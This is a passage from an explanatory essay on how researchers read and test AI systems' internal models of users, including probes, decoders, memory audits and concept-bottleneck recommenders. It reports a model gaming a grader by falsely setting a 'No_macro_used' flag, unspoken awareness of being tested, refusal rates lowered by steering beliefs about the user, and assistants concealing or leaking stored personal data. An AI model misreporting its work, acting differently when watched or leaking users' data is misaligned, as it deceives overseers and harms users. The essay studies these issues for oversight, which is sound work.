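TalkTuner's reading probes were about as accurate as a simpler method. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on counts of words and short phrases in the same conversations, without access to the network's activations. It scored between 92% and 98%, and every reading probe's accuracy fell within its margin of error. The conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so a tool could identify it from the text alone. Chen and colleagues took the probes' higher accuracy in the network's deeper layers as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. That is weak evidence, since deeper layers may just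 arrange the same clues in a form that a simple classifier can use more easily.

Garg proposes to score a probe by how much of the available room it fills:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score a simple classifier can get from the text, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. Some published probes do very well on this measure. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on comparisons of numbers to recognise true statements, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The text classifier scored 0.49 on the translations and the probes scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the probes closed $U = 0.48/0.51 = 0.94$ of the gap between floor and ceiling. In TalkTuner's test conversations, the floor is almost as high as the ceiling, so its accuracies can't show whether the chatbot has a user model.

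A fairer test uses messages whose wording doesn't give away the writer's intent. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) did this with 120 messages to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. A probe on the model's activations was trained to identify what the writer wanted, such as a blunt evaluation or some recognition. It was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on an eighth pair whose words weren't in the training set. The probe could still identify the intent, while a classifier that only counted words scored 48%, no better than chance. The same information was already in the network before it was trained to follow instructions. However, the model represented intent more reliably than it acted on it, so even an accurate reading of that representation may be a poor guide to what the model will do.

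More generally, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out, a high score shows that information is available in the activations but not how much it shapes them. Garg's objection therefore does not undermine TalkTuner's steering results, which are the better evidence that the chatbot has something like a user model. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) found similar evidence in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, which compared matched conversations with and without a demographic cue in five language models. The strength of an internal signal correlated (up to 0.87) with how much the recommendations changed. Removing the signal often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. But whether the researchers could remove one attribute without disturbing the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

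### Training a decoder on what the model assumes

TalkTuner's probes learned from labels that describe the user. The case of the student whom the system took for a novice showed that an overseer needs labels for what the model believes about the user, right or wrong. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, therefore used the model's revealed beliefs as the labels in their training data.

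They began with 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, they generated system prompts (instructions that the assistant sees before the user's first message) that revealed it, such as "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month." They paired each prompt with a question whose answer should depend on the attribute, such as "How many calories should I be eating per day?" Then they ran the pairs through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1-mini judge what each answer assumed about the user.

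They kept a pair only if it passed two checks. The answers had to reflect the intended value more strongly than any other value, and more strongly than answers to the same question without a system prompt. The second check was needed because Llama tends to answer as if people are in the United States, so an answer suited to an American is no evidence that the system prompt influenced it. Of 399,232 pairs, 78,964 (about one in five) passed. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, about one in four did.

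The researchers turned the surviving pairs into questions and answers about what the model assumed, and used them to train a decoder that starts as a copy of Llama. The decoder receives activations only from the user's message, so in the exercise example it can't copy the answer from the system prompt. It has to infer the answer from the prompt's effect on how Llama processes a question about calories.

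When the researchers skipped the filtering, the decoders read user attributes less well. But filtering may also have a drawback, because it leaves only cases where Llama made a clear and consistent assumption. The decoder therefore probably gets few training examples of users about whom Llama made no assumption.

A model's default assumptions about users also make any probe reading harder to interpret. *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated TalkTuner's gender probe on another model. The probe rated a neutral message 94% male. "Dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, and "mum of three" lowered it to 50%.

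Someone who saw "50% male" next to a message from a mother of three would think the tool was broken. The probe works in log-odds, where the neutral message scores 2.75, the father's 5.5 and the mother's 0. Both phrases moved the reading by the same amount in opposite directions, and the mother's result looks odd only because the model started so far towards male. A display would be much easier to read if it showed the default next to the current value.

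### Real conversations

Choi and colleagues also tested their decoders on PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The participants had filled in a survey about themselves, so the researchers could compare what was true of the user, what Llama assumed, and what the decoder reported.

The researchers had difficulty finding out what Llama assumed about the user. When they asked it to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. They eventually found two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia-style summary box and one for an obituary, and kept the conversations in which both implied the same gender. This worked only for gender and only with the 8B model, because every request they tried for other attributes or with the 70B model was heavily biased.

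On the 8B model, the decoder's reading matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time and predicted that belief better than a probe trained on the users' true gender. A tool that reads the model's assumptions should show this pattern. But the decoder misreported Llama's assumption in about one conversation in four, even after the researchers had excluded conversations where that assumption was inconsistent.

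The 70B decoder matched the user's actual gender 47% of the time. This is a poor score, since always giving the same answer would score 50% in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. But without a usable revealed belief for this model, nobody can say how much of the error came from the decoder and how much from Llama's mistaken guesses about the user.

### Why not ask the model?

The same experiment is also the best argument against simply asking the model. When the 70B model was asked what gender it thought the user was, it was right 26% of the time answering in its own words and only 6% of the time with multiple-choice options. The second figure is far below chance, so the model was probably avoiding the question. Choi and colleagues suspect that asking works better on the 8B model because it was trained less thoroughly to refuse such questions, and that asking may become less reliable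 as models become more capable. This is a guess based on two models from one family.

Asking the model requires no access to its activations, so an ordinary user can try it on any chatbot. In Choi and colleagues' tests, asking often worked well for less sensitive attributes, especially when the questions were multiple-choice. On one synthetic dataset, where users described themselves in ways that hinted at their country, occupation or religion, it beat the decoders that hadn't been trained on related attributes.

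A language model asked about its own reasoning may make up the answer. In an experiment from *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a very large prime number (the 9,950th, for example) and supplied the answer as a hint, labelled a "top-secret shortcut". Llama gave the right number, but when asked whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to describe a clever mathematical trick of its own. Decoders that read its activations often revealed the hint.

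Asking the model can also produce a belief it didn't have before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that a follow-up question lets the model look back over the whole conversation and combine clues that it hadn't put together when it wrote its answer. An overseer who asks why an earlier answer was so short would get an opinion that the model formed after writing it.

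One recent method uses the model's answers as training data and then reads its activations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about the user, drawing on about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option, which avoids evasive replies, and averaged over different wordings and orders of the options to get a set of probabilities $b$ for each attribute.

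They then looked for a short summary of the activations $h$ that would be enough to reproduce those answers. A matrix $A$ compresses $h$ into a list of 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. A second matrix $B$ writes the list into another copy of the same model, which has seen the question but none of the conversation:

$$\tilde{h}_{\text{copy}} = h_{\text{copy}} + Bv$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to bring the copy's answers $\hat{b}$ as close as possible to $b$. The copy has no other information about the user, so whatever it gets right must have come through those 128 numbers.

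The researchers also used this data to test probes trained the usual way, on prompts that open with an explicit statement or stereotype about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but about 0.4 on natural conversations. (The score is macro-F1, which counts every category equally.) Probes that used the 128 numbers as input scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on natural conversations. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its probes were trained on the same kind of data as the test. Even so, the older probes' drop in score is a good reason to distrust any accuracy measured only on invented users.

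Holmov and colleagues define a model's belief as its answer when asked directly, while Choi and colleagues infer the belief from answers to other questions. The two definitions could give different results, since a model might pick "university" when asked about a user's education and still explain everything to her as if she had left school early. The second definition seems better for oversight because it concerns how the model treats the user, but it is much harder to measure, as the trouble with PRISM shows.

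### Changing the belief to check the reading

For their control test, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder answered "male" instead of "female", then put the adjusted activations back into Llama and looked at its replies.

One of their decoders takes its input from a single middle layer of Llama, and another from every layer. The two decoders read user attributes about equally well. But when the researchers adjusted the activations to change the single-layer decoder's answer, Llama's behaviour changed much less than the decoder's reading did. An overseer who had tested only that decoder's accuracy would not have known this. The all-layer decoder did better, although its reading also switched almost at once while Llama's behaviour changed gradually.

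This kind of test is a little circular, since the researchers choose the change by looking at the decoder. So they ran another test without using the decoder to choose the change. They traced which neurons led Llama to identify a user as being from France, India or South Korea, found between 8 and 26 for each country, and increased those neurons' activity. As Llama's behaviour moved towards France, the decoder's reading moved with it, though the decoder had not been trained on such changes. Both decoders passed this test. This is probably the best evidence so far that such a decoder tracks something Llama actually uses.

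Holmov and colleagues could change beliefs more forcefully. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering through their 128 numbers changed 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user to the chosen value. Steering the raw activations by the same amount did so for 21% of answers, and a random push did so for 13%. But answers about attributes they weren't trying to change also changed 37% of the time on average. If a dashboard used this method, a user who corrected her income might also change the chatbot's model of her education or politics.

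In all three models, the directions for four user attributes were nearly the same: bad intentions, scepticism of AI, little tolerance for errors and a hostile manner. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical. A panel that listed these attributes separately would show roughly the same judgement four times.

That should interest evaluators, because a good evaluator is sceptical and doesn't tolerate errors, so she may look rather like an attacker to these models. The models' judgement of the user also affects their behaviour. When the researchers pushed Llama's view of the user from adversarial towards benign, its refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Random pushes had a much weaker effect, and so did changing the user's gender.

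Holmov and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability, and note that exploiting it requires access to the model's activations and a tool trained for that model. Someone with such access could remove the refusals in other ways. But an edit button on a dashboard would give ordinary users part of that access. A user could mark herself as trusting and easy-going, which would also remove some of the model's caution. This is a reason to let people read such attributes without letting them edit all of them.

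### Readings without a question

Even with a decoder, someone has to suspect the right thing in advance to know what to ask. Two newer methods put the activations into readable form without needing a question first.

A Predictive Concept Decoder draws its short list from a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the activations, and keeps only the 16 strongest at each word. It learns its concepts from ordinary web text by reading 16 words or word fragments and predicting what comes next from the concepts it kept. The researchers then trained the question-answering part on Choi and colleagues' data, leaving out gender and age for the test. With enough web text, the Predictive Concept Decoder read those two attributes about as well as a decoder that could see all the activations, even though it had discarded most of the information in them.

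The list can be hard to interpret. In one example, the system prompt described the user as a woman, and the user asked about brain fog. An automatic tool had labelled one of the relevant concepts with words such as "her", "girl" and "she", which is clear enough. In another, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A researcher who already knows the answer can see the connection, but a user who found "Jeff" on their dashboard would probably think the chatbot had confused them with someone else.

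Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a language model's activations in ordinary sentences. They consist of two language models. The first receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second produces a reconstruction of the activation, $\hat{h}(z)$, from the text alone. The researchers train both to make the error $\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$ small, so the text has to contain as much information about the activation as possible.

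This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and in some early runs it turned into gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude. The finished models recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their order made little difference, which suggests that the information is in their meaning rather than a hidden code.

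The researchers applied the method to three of Anthropic's own models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are far closer to what people use than the small open models in most of this work. The descriptions mentioned traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, when the model could infer them from context. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a message written entirely in English. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who wrote about suicide and mentioned vodka.

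The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word probably wasn't the cause. The model seemed to keep treating the user as really a Russian speaker. The same pattern appeared in transcripts where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The model had apparently learned from these examples to guess its users' native language and answer in it.

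Here, reading a latent user model helped a developer find the cause of a real problem. Asking questions would probably not have uncovered it, because nobody had reason to ask whether the model thought an English-speaking user was Russian. The user could have done little with the same information except ask for a reply in English.

The method also picks up beliefs about the people who test and grade the model. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True". The method's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in anything it wrote.

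Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. They sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if the description at any of them referred to a test. This happened in 4% of ordinary programming sessions, or two sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It happened in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, the share of responses counted fell or stayed the same.

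Evaluators could use the percentage to compare two versions of a test, but they shouldn't treat it as the model's estimate of the chance that it is being tested. On one evaluation, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's writing did. The researchers think the 50 points where they took descriptions mostly missed the relevant passage, but descriptions taken right next to it didn't show awareness either.

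The descriptions also contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several points in the text. But the researchers could check only claims about the text itself. Checking a claim about the model, such as that it takes the user for a Russian speaker, requires an experiment like the one with the champagne.

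The computation required is another obstacle to using the method for a live display. The method writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for every activation, so the researchers found it impractical to cover every word of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. For now, it suits a developer who is investigating a particular incident.

### What overseers would still want to read

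The attributes in these studies are coarse. Holmov and colleagues sort education into "school" and "university". Chen and colleagues dropped their non-binary category because gender identity was mixed up with sexual orientation in the invented conversations and the resulting probes. Demographic categories suit research because they are easy to label and people worry about bias. But the overseers in the workshop and off-switch examples needed to know how sure the AI was of their priorities and how often it expected them to be wrong.

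*Language Models Model Us* argues that to keep up a sophisticated deception, an AI would need a strong model of what its listener believes, since it would lose her trust by saying something she finds unbelievable. The closest anyone here has come to reading such a model is Holmov and colleagues' attribute for how well the user tolerates errors, which is either "low" or "high" and which the models barely distinguish from hostility. Someone could use a decoder to look for the AI's model of its listener's beliefs today, but to trust the result, they would first need to show that it predicts the AI's behaviour, as Choi and colleagues did for gender.

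The readings are also not unique. TalkTuner's two sets of probes point in different directions for the same attribute, and both can steer the answers. This matters most to an evaluator who wants to confirm that a system has no model of her. A probe may find nothing because it uses the wrong direction, a concept list keeps only 16 entries at a time, and Anthropic's descriptions missed a suspicion that Opus 4.6 had written down. These tools can provide good evidence that a model has made some assumption about its overseer, especially when steering confirms it, but finding no assumption is very weak evidence that the model has made none.

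## Does the record an overseer is shown match what the AI uses?

Hundreds of millions of people use assistants with a settings page for memory, while few will ever see a probe or a decoder. ChatGPT's page has a summary that describes the user's work, hobbies and travel plans in ordinary sentences that the user can correct. Reading this explicit model doesn't require interpreting the network's activations, but the network also processes every message the user sends and can infer other things about her from them. The company may also store information that the page leaves out. An overseer who corrects every line on the page may therefore still not know what the assistant assumes about her.

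According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". A list of sources sometimes appears under an answer, but it may not show everything that shaped the answer. If a user selects "Don't mention this again" for an item, ChatGPT refers to it less often, but the original source remains. The user is then less likely to notice if the item still affects the answers.

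### Who writes the record

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes the background process that has since replaced the list. The process reviews past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers about the user, so that a trip planned for July is later remembered as a trip taken in July. Users see a summary of the result.

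Two studies examined the older notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of them from the histories of 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. The user's message just before the note contained a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory" in only 84 cases (4%). ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 notes from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

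Both studies looked for requests by searching for particular words, so they would probably have missed one like "from now on, answer in French". The true share of unrequested notes may therefore be somewhat lower, but it would have to be much lower to change the conclusion that users mostly don't write this record. They have to open it to find out what it contains. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, the "memory updated" notice didn't appear every time ChatGPT saved something.

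The notes were fairly accurate. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. About half contained psychological information, including one that recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Zaman and Hoque worry that the notes turn passing complaints into lasting traits. In one of their examples, which they altered to protect the user, a question about a cough became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". It is unclear how common this is. Their classifier put only 125 of the 7,051 notes in the category for symptoms, and its results seem inconsistent. It labelled 2,899 notes as health disclosures, but scored all but 1,291 notes as "no personal health data shared".

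These studies will be harder to repeat on the new system. By September 2026, ChatGPT no longer showed individual notes by default, although users could switch back to the old list. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the data users could download no longer included the notes either.

### What the page leaves out

Neither study could show what ChatGPT remembered beyond its notes. Showing that requires knowing everything a user has told the assistant and then checking its answers. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in *FORGETMENOT* with two invented personas, each with 83 attributes in 11 categories, from home address to drug use. They chose rare but plausible values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess.

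In June and July 2026, they gave these details to free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika (a companion chatbot) in ordinary conversations about emails, visas or health. They ran about 3,800 sessions, including the tests that followed. A language model judged whether each reply revealed the right value, and it agreed with human judges on 99% of a sample of 500.

To find out what each assistant had stored, the researchers deleted the chat history but kept the memory. They then checked the memory page, asked a general question ("What do you remember about me?"), and asked about each attribute in turn ("Do you remember my…? If yes, tell me exactly."). Each figure below is the share of the 83 attributes that appeared at least once. Some are calculated from the differences and averages that Jarin and colleagues report.

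| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |

On average, specific questions brought out 21.2 percentage points more of the attributes than the page showed. Jarin and colleagues summarise this as a gap of around 20%. The share of the assistant's memory that the page leaves out is a different figure and can be much larger. ChatGPT recalled 59 attributes when asked specific questions, but its page showed 33, which is 44% fewer. Gemini recalled 25 attributes, and its page showed none of them.

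Claude's gap of zero means only that the two counts were equal. The three checks together found 26 attributes, of which Claude's page showed 21. The researchers found the other five only by asking.

Most users would first ask the AI a general question about what it remembers, as OpenAI's help page suggests doing with ChatGPT. With ChatGPT and Claude, the answer revealed less than the memory page did.

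The researchers also tested what happens when a user asks for a summary or rewrite of pasted text, such as an old email, that contains words like "remember". The assistant may treat those words as an instruction to save the text's contents. The share of attributes Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, from ordinary conversations, but it stored half of them from pasted text. The average gap between what specific questions revealed and what the page showed grew to 25.5 points.

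Even specific questions can fail to reveal what an assistant has stored. In one test, Copilot denied having the persona's date of birth, then revealed it when asked less directly. With all memory switched on, Replika never gave health details when asked directly, but always did when a task called for them. The table therefore probably understates what the assistants had stored, although a few correct answers may be lucky guesses for attributes with few possible values, such as gender. Two personas are also a small sample, and OpenAI was introducing its new memory system during the audit.

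A separate test showed that stored details can affect what an assistant does. The researchers gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to write to an outside recipient. It sent 59 of the 83 stored attributes at least once, although nobody had mentioned them in the current conversation.

### What survives deletion

The researchers then deleted everything they could through the settings, waited 48 hours and asked again. The figures for this test are shares of all responses to the specific questions, so they are lower than those in the first table. For example, ChatGPT recalled 71.1% of the attributes at least once, but only 35.0% of its responses gave the right value. If a user asks once and gets nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

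| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before deletion | Ordinary chats: after | Pasted text: before deletion | Pasted text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

Deletion worked fairly well for Claude and Gemini, even though the researchers couldn't find the option to delete Gemini's memory and could only delete its chats. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed details such as a history of ulcerative colitis and drug use. For Copilot, deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text, so it's hard to treat any one figure as typical of the product.

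Some of what survived may have been awaiting deletion. OpenAI warns that deletion takes time to spread through its systems, and when a user turns off the use of past chats, it schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days. In the meantime, the user's memory page is empty, but the assistant still remembers information about her. Repeating the test a month later would help show whether that information was deleted late or not at all.

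### Deleting "novice"

The personas had stated all these facts themselves. An inference is harder to remove, because the assistant can make it again. Suppose the student from the first section finds the note "novice in operating systems" in the profile and deletes it. For simplicity, assume the network adds up evidence in log-odds. The note counts 2 towards "novice", a note saying "expert" would count −2, and each loosely worded question ("tell me everything about scheduling") counts 1.5.

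| Profile | Messages so far | Log-odds | Network's estimate that the student is a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Novice" | One loose question | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 97% |
| Note deleted | One loose question | 1.5 | 82% |
| "Expert" | One loose question | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| "Expert" | Two loose questions | −2 + 3 = 1 | 73% |

After "novice" is deleted from the student's profile, the answers stay simple because the network still represents the student as probably a novice. Writing "expert" in the profile works for only one question. If a background process later reviews the chat, it may write "novice" back into the profile because the student was getting beginner's explanations.

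Real networks may not add up evidence this neatly, but Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found a similar pattern in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They gave language models invented conversations containing stereotypical cues about the user, then examined the models' activations and answers to questions. The models inferred the user's demographic group from the cues, and for several groups the inference persisted after the user explicitly identified with a different group. The researchers could largely correct this by using a probe to steer the activations towards the stated identity, which a user who can only edit text cannot do.

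Current assistants therefore have both an explicit model and a latent one, and their answers can depend on both. Even developers, who can see everything the company has stored, including what the memory page leaves out, can't tell from the stored text what the network will infer from the student's next question.

### Could a system use only the record?

A designer might try to solve this by making the profile the only route by which information about the user can reach the answer. Concept bottleneck models do something like this for simpler tasks, mostly recognising things in images. The first part of the network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into scores for a list of named concepts, such as "has a curved beak". The second part, $f$, predicts the species of bird from those scores:

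$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes. But the scores often contain information beyond what their names describe, a problem researchers call leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score each digit on two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", using images that contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It should have done no better than chance, 50%, but it got 69% right.

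It could do this because the scores were probabilities. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like a 4, so the exact numbers reveal something about its shape. Similarly, a profile entry of "novice: 0.62" could carry information about the student's native language in its second decimal place without any reader knowing. Rounding the scores to yes or no helps, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal more about the data than one would expect.

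Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the network had concepts for only two. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two gives a score of 0.875, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two classes. The network scored 0.999 because it had learned to pass information about the missing fact through the other two concepts. The workshop assistant in the second section had rows for speed and cost but none for safety. If it had been trained like this network, it might have taken safety into account, and its overseer would have read the result as a preference about speed.

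The problem also affects the field's standard test, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on the concepts a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while published accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may come from real details the annotators missed, since only one person labelled each photograph. But one popular type of model kept extra information about the species in internal numbers that it didn't display, so its predictions couldn't be reconstructed from the displayed scores. When the researchers covered the relevant part of the bird, that model's concept scores hardly changed.

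A mismatch between the record and what the AI uses affects editing as well as reading. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if the "curved beak" score reflects the look of the whole bird, the network learns to treat the score as evidence of the species. Someone who looks at the beak and corrects the score is then using "curved beak" in a sense the network never learned.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because nobody can list every concept a task needs and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. The paper proposes accepting leakage as long as predictions improve when people correct the concepts, and training models so that they do. This seems a reasonable standard for a user model too, since no profile will contain everything that matters about a person.

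People rarely correct every mistake in a record, and correcting only some can make the AI's answers worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to do well once every concept is correct doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose a profile overrates a student's mathematics and underrates their programming, and the two mistakes cancel out. If the student fixes only the programming entry, the answers become too hard. The researchers greatly reduced such harm by also penalising the model in training whenever a single correction made its predictions worse.

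Leakage isn't inevitable. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an image classifier that showed no sign of it in two tests. The first shuffled the concepts, which should reduce a model's accuracy to chance if it relies on their meaning. The second replaced the model's concept scores with the true ones, which shouldn't make it less accurate. But this classifier had a complete set of concept labels. A chatbot with a memory page reads the user's words alongside the profile, so it has no bottleneck.

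### Testing whether the record is the operative one

A displayed record is the one the AI uses if the AI's answers depend on that record and on no other information about the user. The first condition is easier to test, because users can run the auditor's novice-to-expert test from the first section themselves, starting a new chat for each version of the profile.

One comparison isn't enough, because an assistant's answers vary even when the profile stays the same. Suppose the assistant gives a simple answer 80% of the time when the profile says "novice" and 40% of the time when it says "expert". With one try each, the chance of seeing a simple answer for "novice" and a detailed one for "expert" is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. So more than half the time, the user would see no difference or the opposite one. If the profile entry had no effect and 60% of all answers were simple, the user would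 still see the expected change 24% of the time. Ten tries with each profile would give a much clearer result, and a patient user could run them.

For the second half, the user has to look for effects the record can't explain. She could keep the profile at "expert" and make the same request in casual and then in technical language. If the casual version consistently gets simpler answers, the assistant is also judging her by her wording. Trying several kinds of wording helps, since Yan and colleagues note that tests based only on behaviour can reach different conclusions depending on which cues they use.

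She could also ask the assistant for specific facts that the page doesn't show, preferably through a task such as filling in a form, as in the FORGETMENOT audit. A refusal wouldn't show whether the page is complete, but a correct answer in a new chat would prove that it isn't, provided she hasn't left the fact in a file or an old chat that the assistant can still open.

A ChatGPT user can also check her memory summary with a temporary chat, which doesn't use existing memories. She can paste the summary into it and ask a question she has also asked in a regular chat. If the summary contains everything ChatGPT uses, the answers should be similar. If the regular answers keep reflecting something the summary lacks, ChatGPT is getting it from somewhere else. This resembles the test in which Saralajew and colleagues tried to reconstruct predictions from the displayed scores, but it is less exact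 because ChatGPT may give pasted text more or less weight than its own memory.

Other tests need the developer's access. A developer can compare the exact text that the system adds to each request with the page, which would answer most of the questions about hidden storage that Jarin and colleagues had to investigate from outside. Developers can also pair one user's profile with another user's messages, thousands of times, and measure how much the assistant's answers depend on each. To see what the network has inferred but not written down, they need a decoder and steering, and the results can still be wrong.

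The deletion results suggest that clearing an assistant's memory between tests may not give an evaluator a fresh start, and that using a new account is safer. Even a new account may not be anonymous if the model sees the user's e-mail address, as it does in Claude Code.

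## What is lost when the model is made explicit?

A system that used only its readable record would have no hidden model that could conflict with it. The usual objection is that the system would also model people less well, because a short text can't hold everything a network learns from their behaviour. Recommender systems, which choose films, hotels or jobs for people, are a good way to test this because researchers have built them with both readable and hidden user models and can score each kind against people's actual ratings.

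### A vector or a paragraph

Most recommenders keep a list of numbers, called a vector, for each person. In the simplest form of matrix factorisation, a standard method, user $u$ has a vector $p_u$, item $i$ has a vector $q_i$, and the predicted rating is

$$\hat{r}_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i.$$

Training adjusts the numbers in each user's vector until the predicted ratings come close to the known ones. None of these numbers has to represent a nameable trait, such as a liking for thrillers, so a user who saw her vector couldn't correct it.

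Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed replacing the vector with a paragraph. They define two tasks. The first is to summarise a person's ratings, reviews and other behaviour in ordinary language, accurately enough to support recommendations and briefly enough for the person to check. The second is to rank items using only that summary. A network can still draw its own inferences from the summary's wording, but it has no other information about the person.

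In one invented example, a person has liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and disliked *The Hangover*, among other films. A recommender system writes a summary saying that they enjoy films about prison and dislike romantic comedies, and it recommends *The Waterboy*. The person edits the summary to say that they dislike films about drunken behaviour but enjoy the more refined romantic comedies, and the system then recommends *Roman Holiday*.

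Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) built a recommender of this kind in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*. They used 288,693 Amazon reviews of films and television by 4,811 people, and 320,023 TripAdvisor hotel reviews by 9,765 people. For each person, they picked the five features that seemed to matter most, such as a hotel's pool, and used a small language model to write a profile of at most 200 tokens from five reviews about each feature. They then trained GPT-2, an older language model, to predict the person's rating of an item, from 1 to 5, using the profile and the item's title.

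In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) retrained the recommender on the profiles that Ramos and colleagues had generated with Llama 2, an open model. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical error in stars, with large errors counting for more.

| Recommender | Amazon films and TV | TripAdvisor hotels |
|---|---|---|
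| Matrix factorisation | 0.925 | 0.786 |
| Text profile, original result | 0.944 | 0.804 |
| Text profile, reproduction | 0.952 | 0.809 |

The text profile's error was about 2% higher than matrix factorisation's in the original study and 3% higher in the reproduction. Repeating the Amazon training with five other random starting points gave errors between 0.947 and 0.960, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in training. Mamie and van den Bergh also corrected a mistake in the original code, which had used the test data to choose between versions of the model. They couldn't rerun two of the competing systems because the original authors hadn't released the code for them.

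### An edit that doesn't change the ranking

Using a profile that people can read and correct adds 3% of error, which seems a small loss. But when Mamie and van den Bergh tested correcting the profile, they found almost no effect on what the system recommended.

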